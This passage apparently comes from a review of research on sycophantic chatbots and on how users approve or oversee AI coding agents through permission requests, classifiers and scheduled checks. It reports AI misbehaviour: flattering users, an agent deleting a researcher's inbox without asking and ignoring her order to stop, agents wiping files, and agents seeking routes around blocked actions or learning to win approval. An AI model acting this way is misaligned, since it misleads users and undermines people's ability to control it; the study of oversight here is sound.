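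### Flattery

How an agent talks matters as well as how long people use it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied models that approve too readily of what their users have done. It used posts from an online forum where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, responses from 11 models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases.

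They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it, and in the other, 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who got flattering responses felt more in the right than those who got less flattering ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the imagined conflict and 10 percent in the real one. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers about 9 percent higher. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same pattern. The results on repairing the relationship measure what people intended, and some may have apologised anyway once they saw the other person.

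Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. This difference is small; a randomly chosen person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time. People with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people.

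The likely reason is that people compared the chatbot with other people. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one.

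These findings support part of Dautenhahn's claim that agents and human social life reshape each other. Within weeks, an agent's manner can change how people feel about their friends. People also change agents, because preference training builds their choices into later models, and most people in that experiment chose flattery. But nobody has followed the whole cycle to see whether people whose expectations have shifted go on to reward or design a different kind of agent.

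### Agents for long coexistence

Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, worry that people will have to do most of the adapting to robots, because developers train a robot on general data and then keep its behaviour fixed. If the same robot is in every home, homes become more alike, which they call "steamrolling". They see an early case of this in writing, and cite an estimate that 35 percent of computer science abstracts now have the style of a language model.

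They want agents that "co-exist" with people, which requires two things. The influence must be reciprocal, so that the agent and the person each change the other. It must also be meaningful, which they define by comparing life with and without the agent:

*Q*(*t*, with the agent) ≥ *Q*(*t*, without the agent), for every time *t* after some point *T*

*Q* is how good the whole arrangement is, as both the person and the agent evaluate it. A household robot that cleans well may still fail this test if it keeps disrupting its owner's routine. A new robot may be a nuisance for its first month and still pass, because only the time after *T* counts. Kuehn and colleagues also want owners to act as designers who keep shaping the robot after they buy it.

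The definition doesn't specify what *Q* measures. If *Q* is the person's own opinion of the agent, a chatbot could pass by flattering the person who judges it, because people like and trust a chatbot that flatters them. A break from the agent, like the one Zhao and colleagues tested, would be a better guide because it compares people's lives with and without the agent and doesn't rely on what they think of it.

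In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney give a reason to doubt that an agent can be a partner at all, though they weren't responding to this proposal. They argue that people act together by giving each other reasons and recognising each other as conscious. An actor who changes a line can explain why, and the playwright can trust that they both want the play to work. An AI system can produce the new line and an explanation, but Zhang and Varshney think it has no understanding for the playwright to rely on. They conclude that AI should support relationships between people rather than replace them.

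This argument depends on the assumption that AI systems aren't conscious. Its standard is also higher than that of Kuehn and colleagues, since two things can change each other without exchanging reasons. People live happily with animals that never explain themselves. *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (Godin-Dubois, Weissl and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with pet-like robots, which would earn trust slowly through interactions that benefit both sides. The argument is stronger against an agent that gives advice about a quarrel, where its reasons matter. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

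## 2025 and 2026: the person who approves what an AI agent does

When a chatbot gives bad advice about a quarrel, the user decides whether to follow it, but an AI agent built on the same kind of language model can send the angry message itself. It can also edit files, run programs and spend money, and one task may take hundreds of such actions. The most direct safeguard is a permission request, in which the agent waits for the user's approval before taking an action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026.

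### How an agent asks

In a coding agent, the language model only proposes actions. A surrounding program, the harness, carries them out and returns the results to the model, so it can also stop and ask the user first. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six harnesses for working with files:

| Tool | Changing a file in the project | Using a file elsewhere on the computer |
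|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

Agents also run shell commands, which are lines of text that can start almost any program on the computer. Most of the harnesses compare each command with a list of patterns, then allow it, refuse it or ask the person to approve it.

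The user normally sees the command and a few possible answers. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. Codex displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user had to work out from the script that only one word would change. One possible answer was to allow the command and let Codex use the same editing program for future edits without asking.

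Users can also decide in advance which actions need their approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists three settings for each kind of action: always allow, needs approval and block. A user might always allow Claude to read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before work starts. People seem to take this more seriously than approving individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes choices the user cares about, while a request may be for one of fifty routine commands. But approving a plan only helps if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues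 cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would.

Claude Code used to ask the user before every file change and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier now checks each action, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option that passes the final approval to a separate reviewing agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

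### From operator to observer

In 2025 Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for agents. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how the work is divided, while Feng's are named after the user's role:

1. An *operator* directs the agent and makes the decisions.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and the two pass tasks back and forth.
3. A *consultant* supplies expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
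4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky.
5. An *observer* watches and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the work.

An approver is in the loop only for the actions that trigger an approval request. If an agent asks about 5 of its 200 actions, the approver is in the loop for those 5 and at best on the loop for the other 195.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the scale of roles in a pilot survey, but participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret. One reason may be that people change roles within a session, for example from collaborator during planning to approver during the work. The researchers replaced the roles with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work and used it to survey 203 developers.

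Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1 percent. An agent's autonomy therefore depends much more on who uses it than on the kind of work it does, which is a problem if some kinds of work are more dangerous than others.

### What people do with the requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from before auto mode became the default. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the time from the user's instruction until Claude stops, and half of all turns lasted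 less than about 45 seconds.

Growing trust may explain some of the rise in automatic approval, but there are other possible reasons. The program asked about everything until users changed its settings, so some beginners may have wanted fewer requests from the start. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of individual requests, and that 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users could be reading the requests and still approving nearly all of them, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Wu and colleagues therefore asked 203 developers directly, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as letting the agent use the internet or run privileged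 commands.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly different, with 61 percent approving actions without close review. Reviewing code and approving actions are separate checks, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to make developers more careful, though the survey can't show why, and it measures only what people believe about their own habits.

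Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. Some describe real damage, including wiped drives, and others describe only a weakness that somebody had noticed. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched off approval requests, and in 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it. A few reports involved both.

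In most of the 105 cases, nobody had been asked for approval, so the cases are better evidence that people opt out of approval than that they approve badly. The researchers found a fault in the model in 168 reports and in the harness in 218, so the user was not the main source of fault overall. The reports can't give a failure rate, because people rarely post about a bad command they rejected in time.

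In the most direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

This is the best available evidence for approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests, but it has two weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may include more people who clicked quickly from the start.

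### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than tiredness. They trace the human in the loop of an AI agent to three older roles: the person in aviation who prevents unintended harm, the person who authorises serious actions by autonomous weapons, and the person in machine learning whose responses help train the system. Someone who clicks "allow" in a coding agent may be doing all three.

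The person who approves an agent's actions is also its user and has a job to finish. A developer who refuses a command delays their own work, whereas a radiologist gains nothing by calling a mammogram normal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved, but a developer working alone is both the overseer and the person who benefits.

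Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces more plans, commands and results than its user can review.
2. The user gets tired of requests and approves them with less thought.
3. The user does less of the work by hand, and so loses the skill and knowledge needed to judge it.
4. Developers train later agents on these careless approvals, and the agents become better at winning approval than at deserving it.

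The direct evidence of overload comes from people's own accounts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents wrote. Most developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The evidence on inattention now includes Anthropic's test as well as decades of experiments with pilots and plant operators.

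The evidence for lost skill comes from work other than supervising an agent that acts on its own. Bainbridge predicted the loss for plant operators, and the Polish colonoscopy study found a decline among doctors. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would measure how well developers find faults without help, before and after some of them spend six months working with an agent.

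Mitchell and colleagues present the step about training as a possibility. The nearest precedent is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. It shows that careless approval of answers can make a model worse, but no published case yet shows the same for permission clicks.

The slogan also treats two problems with different causes and cures as one. Answering requests tires the overseer, and rest may relieve that fatigue. Delegating the work may make the overseer less competent because they no longer practice it themselves, and they would lose just as much practice if they never supervised the agent.

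Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people aren't adapting.

### Watching instead of approving

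Anthropic interprets its usage data as a sign that users adapt with experience. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users don't have to approve every action (Baum and Laux's "gate") as long as they can intervene when it matters (their "switch").

The numbers fit this reading but don't establish it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less flattering conclusion from them, that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In about 32 percent, users supplied missing information or corrections, but 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to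 continue alone. Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three commercial agents. One agent let users take over its screen at any moment, but six of the eight said this left them unsure when to check. They had to keep watching to catch an error as it happened, so the agent saved them little time.

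Watching an agent also gives no protection against an action that takes only a second. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough to treat separately. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would need to ask for approval about four times, and its user could watch the other actions or ignore them. However, the estimate comes from a model that judged each action on its own, and an action that looks reversible may not be if the user has no backup.

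No published experiment has randomly assigned people either to watch an agent or to approve its steps, and then counted the harm in each group. For now, the case for watching rests mainly on evidence that people are bad at approving an agent's steps.

### Fewer requests

Auto mode goes furthest in sparing people's attention, because it gives most of the approving to a machine. The classifier was shown the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 937 of those commands, or 89 percent. The testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. A system that stopped a command if either the classifier or the tester blocked it would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent, so a person clicking through every request would have added almost nothing.

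Results from real use also favor auto mode, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The classifier also missed 11 percent of the planted commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

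That spring, Wang and colleagues had argued that nobody trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and that experience justified this distrust. Industry practice has changed since then. They also argued, more persuasively, that an instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the user would hate to lose, and that a better model can't recover information nobody gave it. A classifier can recognise a command that would be dangerous for anyone more easily than one that is wrong only for this user.

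People might look more carefully if a machine sent them only the doubtful cases. Yan tested a similar idea with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, and seven went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

| How permission worked | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
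|---|---|---|
| The person answered every request | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to people, so it had picked out the right ones. People approved 46 percent of them, compared with 40 percent when they had to answer every request. They showed no sign of paying closer attention when the number of requests was cut by nearly half. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and a benefit might appear only after fifty or a hundred.

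Rules did worst, mainly because people left most decisions for later. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that then went ahead, they had personally approved 133. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, almost everyone let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind.

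Zhong and colleagues reduce permission requests in another way, by making mistakes reversible. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user reviews them all at the end. The agent doesn't need permission for these changes because the user can still discard them. It does ask before accessing sensitive files, because the user can't undo an agent's reading of a password.

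On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as before and needed less from the user. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, they noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. These results are encouraging about the agents, but they don't show whether a tired user would spot those three in a list of changes.

### Choosing when to ask

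Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Most checks are wasted if the user checks after every step, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it if the user checks only at the end. People in their first study dealt with errors in a regular order. They checked whether the result was right, searched the history for the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

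A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *q*, a check takes *c* seconds, and finding and redoing a mistake takes *d* seconds for every step since the last check. If the user checks every *k* steps, the expected time per step is:

*c*/*k* + *d*[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

With *c* = 10, *d* = 20 and *q* = 0.05, a task of 30 steps takes the user 5.5 minutes if they check every step, 8 minutes if they check only at the end, and 3.1 minutes if they check every third step. When mistakes are rare, the best interval is roughly:

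*k*\* ≈ √(*c* / (*dq*))

This gives an interval of about 3 steps between checks here. If the agent made a fifth as many mistakes, the interval would rise to about 7 steps, so the number of checks should fall more slowly than the number of mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' full model also allows some steps to be riskier than others and places the checks accordingly.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited pictures and played a cooking game. The results appeared at CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Scheduled checks shortened the tasks by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The agents' accuracy was fixed and known, and the tasks had clear right answers. The model assumes that a person who checks will notice an error, so it can't address the inattention that Anthropic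 measured.

A schedule also takes no account of any signal the agent may have of its own uncertainty. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of guessing. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11 percent it asked for approval. It is harder to choose between approaches without reading them than to approve an action without reading it.

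Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised their success by up to 74 percent. That is good evidence that questions help an agent do what its user wants. It is less clear that they prevent accidents, because an agent can ask only about doubts it has. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent recorded that it had selected 4 July for a trip when the screen showed 9 July, so it had no reason to ask. An agent that asks questions can also stall when nobody answers, as the Electric Elves did.

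### Showing what an action will do

Approval requests could also include more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, and several steps later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the file contains the full invoices.

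They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each person judged 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
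| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Decisions were clearly better when approvers had more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement saved some time compared with reading the log.

Real users may gain less than these volunteers did. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so it was worth reading every one. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand has much less reason to do so. The most detailed request also took 17 seconds longer than the shortest, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 requests. Such detailed requests are practical only if there are few of them, so this remedy depends on the others.

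Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

### Resting and rotating reviewers

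None of these designs restores an overseer who is already tired or out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations enforce breaks, share long tasks among several people, and rotate staff between work with an agent and work without one. They also suggest planting known errors among an agent's actions and having anyone who misses one take a break, change tasks or retrain.

These are proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation with people who review AI agents. The nearest support is automation research from the 1990s, in which people caught more failures after they had done the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. Anthropic's experiment could be adapted to test the effect of a break. Half of the testers would rest after 50 requests while the others carried on, and then both groups would receive a dangerous command.

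Software that plants errors to measure how carefully people review also lets employers monitor them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that managers could use the results to judge performance. Staff who expect that may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. Rotation also requires more than one reviewer. A freelance developer working alone can take a break or write some code by hand, but still has to answer the next request.
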